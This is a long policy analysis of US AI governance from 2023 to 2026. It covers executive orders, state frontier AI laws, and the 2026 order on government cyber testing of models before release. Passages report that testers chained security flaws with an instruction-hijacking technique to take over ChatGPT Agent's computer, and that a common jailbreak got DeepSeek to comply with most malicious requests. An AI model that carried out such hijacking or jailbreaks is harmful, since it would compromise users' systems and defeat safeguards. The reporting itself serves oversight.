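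The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, could read internal documents and question officials. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 13 requirements and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. But GAO had selected requirements that had clear deliverables, were due by the end of March 2024 and concerned the government's own management and hiring, such as convening a council and issuing guidance on pay. None came from section 4, which covered testing and security. GAO also did not consider lateness in its ratings. One of the 13 requirements, a framework for prioritising new technologies in the government's security review of cloud services, was due in January 2024, but the responsible agency issued the final version on 27 June.

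GAO's next audit, in December 2024, examined a task from section 4. Agencies had to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure such as water and power. They submitted all 17 assessments, so a checklist would have recorded the task as complete, but GAO found that none covered everything a sound assessment needs. None measured both how much harm an event could do and how likely it was, so none established a level of risk. Seven partly addressed how to reduce the risks and ten did not, according to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government’s AI risk assessments, watchdog says*. Agencies complained that 90 days was too short, and GAO also blamed incomplete instructions from the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026 the Department still had not made the corrections GAO wanted, and it expected to finish them in March 2027.

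Earlier AI orders had fared worse. In December 2022, Stanford researchers described the implementation of two orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020 as weak and inconsistent, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. They could publicly verify the implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of the 45 requirements. The 2023 order's 71 per cent at 180 days is not strictly comparable, because it covers only tasks that were due and that the White House had reported as complete. Still, agencies were publishing more than before. The researchers gave some of the credit to the 2023 order's drafting, which set clearer tasks and deadlines and named who was responsible for each.

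### Two orders in three days

Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's directives. Revoking an order does not undo what officials have already done under it, so published agency guidance and signed agreements remain in place until someone withdraws them.

Executive Order 14179, signed on 23 January, set a new policy of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI. It required the President's advisers to immediately review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under the revoked 2023 order, according to the text reprinted on the website CustomsMobile. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. The review included the October 2024 national security memorandum, which Biden had issued to meet a requirement of the 2023 order. Trump also gave his advisers 180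 days to write an action plan and the budget office 60 days to revise its rules on agencies' use of AI.

### What fell and what survived

The reporting duty ended first because it depended on Biden's instruction to the Commerce Department. The rule that would have made it permanent was only a proposal, so officials could stop working on it. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which authorised the duty, remained available to any President who wanted to send the questions again.

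The budget office rewrote its rules instead of abolishing them. Its March 2024 memorandum had required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish lists of their AI uses and take precautions with systems that could affect people's rights or safety. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that agencies had taken significant steps on leadership by January 2025. In early April, about ten days late, the office issued two replacements, one on using AI and one on buying it. They put more weight on speed and American products, but kept the chief AI officers and the published lists. Agencies still had to test "high-impact" systems, such as those that help decide who receives a benefit, before using them.

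Much of this continuity came from Congress. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the budget office to give agencies guidance on AI, and a 2022 statute requires the lists. Trump could change the contents, but he could not leave agencies without guidance unless Congress repealed the law. But these rules cover the government's own systems and place no duty on a developer that sells only to the public.

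NIST's guidance survived because following it was voluntary. It imposed no costs that a company could ask the new administration to remove, and NIST did not need the 2023 order to publish it. Congress had told the agency in 2020 to write a framework for managing AI risks, and the 2024 profile on generative AI supplemented that framework.

The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also outlasted the order, which had never mentioned them. Each was a voluntary agreement between one company and one agency, and both sides benefited. In 2025 government testers found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent's instructions, and in about half of their attempts they could take over the computer it was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business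 day.

Elizabeth Kelly left the US AI Safety Institute in February 2025. In June, before the testers' results appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as an end to regulation disguised as national security. CAISI was to be the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, look for hidden dangers in foreign models, and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. But the risks Lutnick listed included cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which the old Institute had also studied. The administration kept the Institute's staff and methods because it wanted to answer many of the same questions.

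CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025, shows the new emphasis. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. CAISI also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives. CAISI has orders to promote American AI, so it has an obvious interest in such results, but a jailbreak gap this large is hard to attribute to bias in the choice of tests.

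### Testing and security in the Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, which Executive Order 14179 had called for, appeared on 23 July 2025. It lists more than 90 federal policy actions, according to Software Improvement Group, a software consultancy. Some concern jobs and training, but many cover the same subjects as section 4 of Biden's order.

The plan made CAISI the lead agency for evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and hacking. It called for the government to recruit AI researchers and update its tests as models improved. It also proposed a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on keeping AI systems under control. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its risk framework, and CAISI was to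 examine Chinese models for censorship.

The plan's security proposals deal mainly with theft from American developers. Defence, intelligence and homeland security officials were to help developers protect their models from hackers and disloyal employees, much as Biden's October 2024 memorandum had proposed. The plan also called for technical standards for high-security data centres, where the government could run sensitive AI work, and for a centre where critical infrastructure operators could share warnings about AI-related threats.

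None of this required developers to do anything. The plan has no counterpart to the 2023 order's reporting duty and no training-compute threshold, and CAISI still needed a company's permission to examine an unreleased model. The plan's recommendations bind agencies only where a later order, budget or contract puts them into effect. The plan did establish that a Republican administration hostile to the phrase "AI safety" would keep testing models for dangerous capabilities.

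### A condition on companies that sell to the government

On the day the plan appeared, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its preamble includes a complaint about an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Popes and Vikings. Agencies may buy a large language model only if its developer follows two principles. The first, truth-seeking, includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers.

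The order works through contract terms that require sellers to follow the principles. If a seller breaks them and fails to correct the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the seller the cost of shutting the system down. The order places no duty on developers that do not sell to the government, and its preamble acknowledges that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market.

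Officials can at least partly test truth-seeking, since they can check whether a model gets dates right. Neutrality is harder to test, because people who disagree about politics also disagree about which answers are neutral. The order therefore lets sellers comply through disclosure, for example by showing the agency a model's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it. Sellers do not have to hand over model weights. The budget office published detailed guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after its deadline, and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

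This use of procurement is fairly safe legally because the condition, unlike the vaccine mandate, concerns the product the agency is buying. The order could still affect what the public receives, because training a frontier model is expensive and a developer may prefer to adjust one model for everybody rather than maintain a separate version for federal customers.

### Executive Order 14365 and the limits of an order against the states

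States enacted 145 AI laws in 2025 while the federal government was removing requirements. That was over 50% more than the year before, according to figures quoted by S&P Global. The administration wanted Congress to stop the states, but Congress declined twice, according to the law firm Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and negotiators later left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which targets state AI laws.

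The order could not cancel any state law. Under the Constitution, state law gives way only when it conflicts with the Constitution itself, a treaty, a federal statute, or a rule that an agency makes under a statute. A President's instruction to his staff is none of these. The law firm Proskauer therefore told employers that the order had no immediate effect on existing AI laws. If Trump had declared state AI laws void, he would also have been acting against Congress's recent refusals, and a President's authority is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

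He instead ordered officials to pressure the states by other means. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be challenging state AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution.

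The task force can sue on several grounds, none of them easy. It can argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens commerce between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. It can also argue that existing federal regulations override the state law, but this requires a federal regulation that conflicts with the state law, and the administration had spent the year opposing federal rules on AI. A claim that a state is compelling speech looks more promising against some laws, because it relies on the First Amendment and needs no federal AI statute.

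The order also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws on model outputs. The theory is that a company deceives its customers if it distorts a model's answers to comply with state law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state standards, but only after Commerce had published its list.

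Finally, the President's advisers were to draft a bill for Congress. The draft could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress, and nothing in the text of the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law, although Secure Privacy, a compliance company, has described these as areas the order does not touch.

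### Broadband money as leverage

The strongest financial pressure came through a $42.45 billion programme to extend broadband. The administration had cut the cost of building the networks, and states hoped to spend the leftover money on related purposes such as training. POTs and PANs' *New BEAD*, a telecoms consultant's blog post, puts the leftover amount at more than $20 billion. Trump directed Commerce to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for that money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies had to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their own grants. A state that already had such a law might keep its grant by making a binding promise not to enforce the law while the funding lasted.

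Congress did not mention AI laws when it wrote the broadband statute. According to Lawfare, the administration's implicit theory is that officials may consider AI policy when they judge whether a state's spending plan serves the public interest. That stretches a power to judge how a state spends money into a power to judge its unrelated legislation. In March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the head of the broadband agency that Congress had deliberately allowed states a wide range of uses for these funds. The Ninth Circuit's 2018 ruling on sanctuary cities, which stopped Trump from withholding grants on conditions Congress had not set, would help a state that sued, but even a governor who expects to win may not want to wait years for the money.

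### Missed deadlines and the first lawsuits

The Justice Department created the task force by memorandum on 9 January 2026, just inside the deadline. It had brought no lawsuits by March, according to the law firm Baker Botts, because under the order, Commerce was first meant to identify the laws to challenge.

Three tasks were due on 11 March 2026: the Commerce Department's list of state laws, the broadband conditions and the FTC's statement. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that agencies had neither completed nor announced any of them. The FCC's 90-day deadline had not started, because it would run from the list's publication. The advisers sent Congress their recommendation in March, but it was a four-page set of priorities, not a bill. Axios attributed the delays partly to the difficulty of devising policies that would survive in court. Meanwhile, White House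 officials were calling legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed.

The first court case began without the list. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April over its law against algorithmic discrimination, the only state law that Trump's order mentions, and the Justice Department joined on 24 April, according to Secure Privacy. By July the state had repealed the law, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), although the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes it as revised. The lawsuit may have sped up the change, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law once before Trump signed the order. In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI in another case, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify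 ban* (Raw Story, 2026).

The FTC published its proposed statement in July, almost four months late, after a 2–0 vote. It still used Colorado's law as its example. The FTC argued that federal regulation implicitly overrides such a state law wherever the two conflict. A policy statement only describes how an agency intends to use its powers and does not have the force of law, so a court would have to find the conflict in the FTC Act of 1914 itself.

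The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the FTC cannot displace state AI laws that Congress has left alone, and that a federal agency would violate the First Amendment by deciding which AI outputs are accurate. The second objection is awkward for the administration, which accused states of compelling speech in its own order. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) also commented, in a joint filing with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia.

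### The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

Colorado's law was about discrimination in decisions such as hiring. For frontier models, the more important targets are three state laws on catastrophic risk, which now require some of what the 2023 order had required and much that it had not. California was likely to be the state most exposed to Trump's order because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

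California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, but unlike the order, it clearly counts the compute used for later refinement. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, which they could not do with the confidential reports to the Commerce Department.

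New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order. Two Republican members of Congress had asked for the Act to be among the administration's targets, arguing that it would make New York a "de facto national regulator", S&P Global reported. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

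Illinois passed its law, SB 315, after the order, and the governor signed it in July 2026. It too takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, and it is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither the 2023 order nor any federal instrument that replaced it in 2025 required outside checks of developers' safety claims.

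These laws do not dictate a model's outputs, so the FTC's theory about truthful outputs hardly applies to them. The order's other test, on compelled disclosure, applies more directly. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and policed hate speech and disinformation. A challenger could argue that requiring a safety framework similarly forces a company to state opinions on a disputed subject. California could answer that a framework describes what a company does about the dangers of its own product, and that most leading developers published such documents before any law required it. California seems to have the stronger argument, though courts have rarely considered the question.

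Members of Congress have tried to settle the matter by statute. A draft by two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026), which would protect them from repeal by a later President's order. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a stricter draft, which would also override state laws but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Ten days after that report, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI immediately (Minnesota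 Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

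## June 2026: the order on government access to models before release

In early 2026 the Trump administration still required nothing of frontier developers before they released a model. Its attitude shifted after 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the problem.

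An attacker who has found a flaw still has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do damage. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training also left Mythos Preview overnight to find ways of running their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete exploit by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to write exploits. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers were likely to reach it soon whether or not they were trying to.

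Anthropic decided not to put the model on general sale. It gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software before attackers had similar tools. The work was urgent because more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

Federal officials had no settled procedure for deciding who should get such a model first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. OpenAI soon had a model, GPT-5.5, that was almost as capable. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, the White House reportedly stopped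 Anthropic from adding companies to Glasswing but did not examine OpenAI's similar programme as closely. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly criticised the idea.

### The May agreements and the draft of 21 May

While the White House argued, the Commerce Department extended its existing arrangement. On 5 May its testing centre, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before and after public release. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the new administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations,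 including some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. The agreements also allowed for testing in classified settings.

The draft executive order would have added the intelligence agencies to this. Developers could have given the government up to 90 days with their most capable models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had phoned him to object, as had Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, whose company xAI had signed its agreement with CAISI about two weeks earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support for the order.

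Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would become de facto licensing, with developers needing government approval that no law required, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Someone in the industry raised a more practical worry with Axios, that developers might be unable to share a model with allied governments' testers during the 90 days. That same week, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters had asked him to go further and make testing and approval mandatory.

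He signed the order privately twelve days later, on 2 June. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the May draft in full. Apart from small wording changes, the signed text differs from the draft in two ways. It cuts the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30, and it adds the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult. The draft had named only the director of NIST, who works under the Secretary.

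BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's briefing, notes that some in the industry had wanted 14 days. It calls the outcome a minor win for Sacks because nearly everything the companies disliked remained in the order. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* gives Sacks more credit, for keeping the framework voluntary, limiting it to advanced models and, with another official, pushing for a clause against licensing. But the May draft already contained all three. He may well have won them earlier in the negotiations, but cancelling the ceremony seems to have gained the industry only the shorter window.

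The change to the consultation list is small, but it concerned a dispute between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies, which had both wanted to lead the testing. Commerce ended up with a more senior voice in the consultations but no control over the testing.

### Section 3, from the official text

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the official text of Executive Order 14409. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the testing arrangements. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends the government's most sensitive systems. Homeland Security was to act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure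 Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks.

Section 3(a) required the departments to develop a classified process for benchmarking how well a model can hack, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The threshold depends on what the model can do, whereas the 2023 order's reporting duty depended on training compute. A capability threshold should cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking, but a developer cannot work out a model's score on a classified test before training starts.

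The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, after consultation with CISA, White House advisers and others. The phrase is ambiguous. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, take it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the director also sets the threshold. This second reading fits the grammar better, because the preceding sentence is about determining the threshold.

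Section 3(b) told the departments to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could use it to ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. The government's responsibilities include protecting the developer's trade secrets and guarding against leaks by its own staff. The order does not state what should happen if the tests go badly.

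Section 3(c) adds that officials may not treat anything in section 3 as permission to make developers get a licence or other government approval before they build, publish or release a new model.

The clause protects developers less than it appears to. It limits only section 3, and an executive order alone could not have created a licensing power. Officials can still restrict a model under any statute that allows it. The Congressional Research Service noted that within weeks the government had used other means to require Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model.

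### Thirty days before what

Under the order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the date on which they intend to release it "to other trusted partners". These partners, such as banks and software companies, get the model early to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Many accounts instead place the 30 days before the model's public release, including Fortune (2026) on the day Trump signed the order and the introduction to *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues), a set of reactions from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank.

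Suppose a developer gives the government a covered model on 1 September for the full 30 days. Partners can start using it on 1 October. If they need six weeks to find and patch flaws, the public gets the model in mid-November, more than ten weeks after the government did. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partners' stage, so a developer could release the model to the public one day after its partners get it, or wait longer than six weeks.

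The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave officials the model two days before its partners would still be within the wording. The order does not cover a developer that releases a model straight to the public without giving partners access first. Whoever drafts the framework would presumably treat public release as the deadline in that case, but would have to add that rule.

It is also unclear what happens if the government has not finished its review when the time runs out. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes that the developer should be free to release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. She would also limit the possible outcomes of a review to a fixed list, from "proceed" to a restriction under a named statute, and let developers appeal to a different authority. The order provides for none of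 this. These omissions would matter much more if developers could not, in practice, ignore an adverse result.

### Flaws, patches and prosecutions

Much of the order is about defending computers, beginning with the government's own. Section 2 gave officials 30 days to "prioritize" the defence of military and other national security systems, an instruction too vague to check. The order was more concrete about CISA, which had to issue binding operational directives. These are compulsory security instructions to civilian federal agencies, and they do not bind the armed forces, the states or private companies.

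CISA issued Directive 26-04 on 10 June. It requires agencies to repair software flaws in order of risk, the most dangerous within three days, and gives them 180 days to prepare for the new deadlines, according to ExecutiveGov. That period ends on 7 December 2026. The directive does not apply to contractors, but *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a law firm's alert, points out that CISA also told agencies to review their contracts with companies that run federal systems. Some companies may therefore find similar duties in their contract terms.

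The order also directed CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Rosen and O'Brien's colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, doubt that access alone will help organisations with small budgets and few security staff, which would still need people to fix the flaws the tools find.

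The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and any AI companies and infrastructure operators that wished to join. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate who scans which software, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should go out first. This seems sensible because, if dozens of organisations scan the same widely used program with similar models, its maintainers may receive the same report dozens of times, along with false ones.

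Many people were puzzled that the Treasury was put in charge of the clearinghouse. Sara Ann Brackett, who contributed to the piece by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, notes that CISA and NIST already duplicate each other's work on software flaws and that the existing national database has a very large backlog. Adding a third body without extra money could make that worse. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had made no specific request for clearinghouse funds in its 2027 budget. The Service adds that putting so much sensitive information in federal systems may attract attackers.

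Matthew Ferren offers a partial defence in *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of commentaries he and Nguyen wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations. He says the Treasury may be one of the few parts of the government with staff to spare. CISA had shrunk from 3,400 people to 2,200 under Trump, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?*, and the order's plan to hire more security specialists, reportedly 800, would not make up the loss.

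The clearinghouse can help only as fast as people install patches. Ferren argues that finding flaws is often the easy part for defenders, while school districts and water plants struggle with basic precautions. By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced, after several weeks of work with partners and the government, that about 150 more organisations would join, so the number of known flaws was about to grow again.

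Section 4 directs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or to commit other crimes while doing so. Only Congress can create new offences, so the section relies on existing laws against identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. It also mentions people who use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to get data unlawfully. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advises companies that this is an area of increasing focus, but notes that the Supreme Court complicated such cases in *Van Buren* (2021) by reading the main hacking statute narrowly. The Court held that a person who is entitled to open a file does not break the statute by opening it for a forbidden purpose. A user whose agent defeats a password may therefore face prosecution, but one whose agent misuses a login provided by an employer probably would not, at least under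 that statute.

The order does less to protect the models themselves. Its statement of policy mentions theft by foreign adversaries, but no later section requires developers to guard their model weights or helps them do so. Three days later, Trump issued a national security memorandum that partly fills this gap. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with companies on the security of data centres and advanced AI, for example by sharing information and testing defences together. Like Biden's memorandum of October 2024, it offers companies help but does not set a security standard.

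### What the benchmark does not measure

The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". It would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking, even if the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen or a chemical weapon, or could automate AI research. Some researchers fear that automating AI research would let capabilities grow faster than anyone could test them. The 2023 order's questions to developers covered biological weapons and self-replication as well as hacking.

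CAISI can still test for these risks under its own agreements. But it has between 20 and 30 full-time employees, and a finding about pathogens does not trigger the order's stages of government access and early release to partners. IAPS researchers want capabilities in other dangerous fields to count towards whether a model is covered. The administration could reply that hacking was the danger it had actually seen, and that a narrow test is better than a broad one that agencies never finish. A narrow test is a reasonable place to start, but the order does not require anyone to widen the benchmark later.

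Another gap in the order concerns models that a developer keeps for its own use. The government's access depends on the date the developer plans to release the model to others, so without such a date the 30 days never begin. Companies usually use their best models internally well before selling them, and may decide never to sell some because they are too dangerous or so useful for research. O'Brien argues that the NSA should include these models in its process whatever the developer plans to do with them.

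Testing a model by itself can also understate what it can do. Vinh Nguyen, Ferren's fellow commentator, warns that a model that looks unremarkable in isolation may become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and real networks. He would assess the whole system, which would capture the risk better but take much more work, because developers constantly update their systems and customers build new ones that the developers never see.

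### Whether developers will take part

A developer in a hurry can decline to give the government access before release. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who leads the Atlantic Council's technology programmes, thinks it is easy to imagine one developer rushing a model to market while a rival waits for the government. A developer that cooperates bears the burden of doing so, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

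Ferren still expects the leading American companies to take part, if only to forestall stricter rules. CSIS points out that five of them already had agreements with CAISI, so for them the order mainly extends an existing practice to more agencies, which makes them less likely to refuse. The five do not include Meta, whose chief executive lobbied against the May draft, or any foreign developer. Ferren also notes that researchers have reproduced some of Mythos Preview's methods with models whose weights anyone can download. Participation by the leading companies may therefore give defenders more time, but it cannot keep the capability from spreading.

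Commerce had designated CAISI as developers' main contact for testing, but the order created a second process under the NSA for one part of the same work. DeBlanc-Knowles fears that this will confuse developers, and companies that want to cooperate may not know which agency to contact. The argument for involving the NSA is that it knows more about real attacks and can use classified information in its tests. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to such information. However, CAISI's May agreements did provide for classified testing, which weakens the case for a separate process without removing it. The agencies could fix most of this by giving developers a single point of contact and sharing the results, and they could arrange this when they consult Commerce, as the order requires.

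### The case against any vetting

Some critics think the government should not vet models before release at all. In May, when the administration was reportedly considering formal approval of new models, Lyons argued in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that models cannot be approved the way medicines are. A regulator can measure a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, but a language model can receive a practically endless variety of inputs, and even its developer cannot predict all its failures. Lyons therefore thinks a safety certificate would give false comfort, and would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Lyons adds that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without any government order, and that lawsuits will give other developers reason to be careful.

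His argument is strong against an approval scheme, but much of it does not apply to Executive Order 14409. The NSA decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to warrant early access for defenders, not whether it is safe. Testers can show that a model writes working exploits without predicting everything else it might do. Lawsuits come after the damage, and Anthropic's restraint is weak evidence about other companies. Anthropic itself warned in April that such capabilities would soon spread, potentially to developers less committed to using them safely.

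The stronger objection is that access before release causes delay. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) defends the May draft but accepts that companies taking part would release models later than those that did not. It also cites Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that developers had recently released six models within three months. If all six had been covered and had used a full 90-day window, testers would have had about six models to examine at any one time. With a 30-day window, they would have had about two. The shorter window therefore reduces the burden on a small testing staff as well as on the companies.

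It also leaves less time for each model. Theo Bearman, one of the IAPS researchers, reports that outside evaluators have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the time developers allow them. Raul Brens Jr., another Atlantic Council contributor, says Washington took about 60 days to respond to Mythos Preview, and asks whether slow-moving institutions can prepare in half that time.

Frazier and Rozenshtein mainly reply to accelerationists, who oppose slowing AI development, that cancelling the order would not have prevented government involvement. Officials were already negotiating access to models privately, case by case and without stable rules. After a serious attack, they would probably improvise something harsher. A written, voluntary procedure at least gives companies terms they can dispute in advance. This argument depends on companies being able to read the procedure. By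 September 2026 the administration had finished the framework but not published it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the system as de facto licensing.

### A secret threshold, and a proposal for outside assessors

The order itself makes only the benchmarking process secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) explains that a published test would show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect. But she objects that a developer's own staff may not learn the criteria unless they have security clearances, and that smaller companies and academics cannot tell whether the NSA treats everyone alike. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives its auditors no role. Days after Trump signed it,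 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments, which had been the main public evidence of what government testers were finding.

De Mooy accepts that some details must stay secret, but she thinks the threshold can be public. For decades, export control rules have listed the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that require a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Hacking ability cannot be reduced to a single number like key length, but officials could still publish a description, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without human help. Developers could then judge roughly whether their models met the threshold, while attackers would learn almost nothing.

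The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, focuses on the NSA's double role of setting the standard and deciding who meets it, which leaves nobody outside the agency in a position to catch its mistakes. The NSA's director must consult other officials, but they also work for the President, and several of their offices have little technical staff.

In October 2026 the Federation proposed two changes that would keep the order's structure. The Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres, non-profit bodies that work under long-term government contracts. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. They already have secure buildings, relevant experience and working relationships with the agencies involved. Their contracts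 restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for government use.

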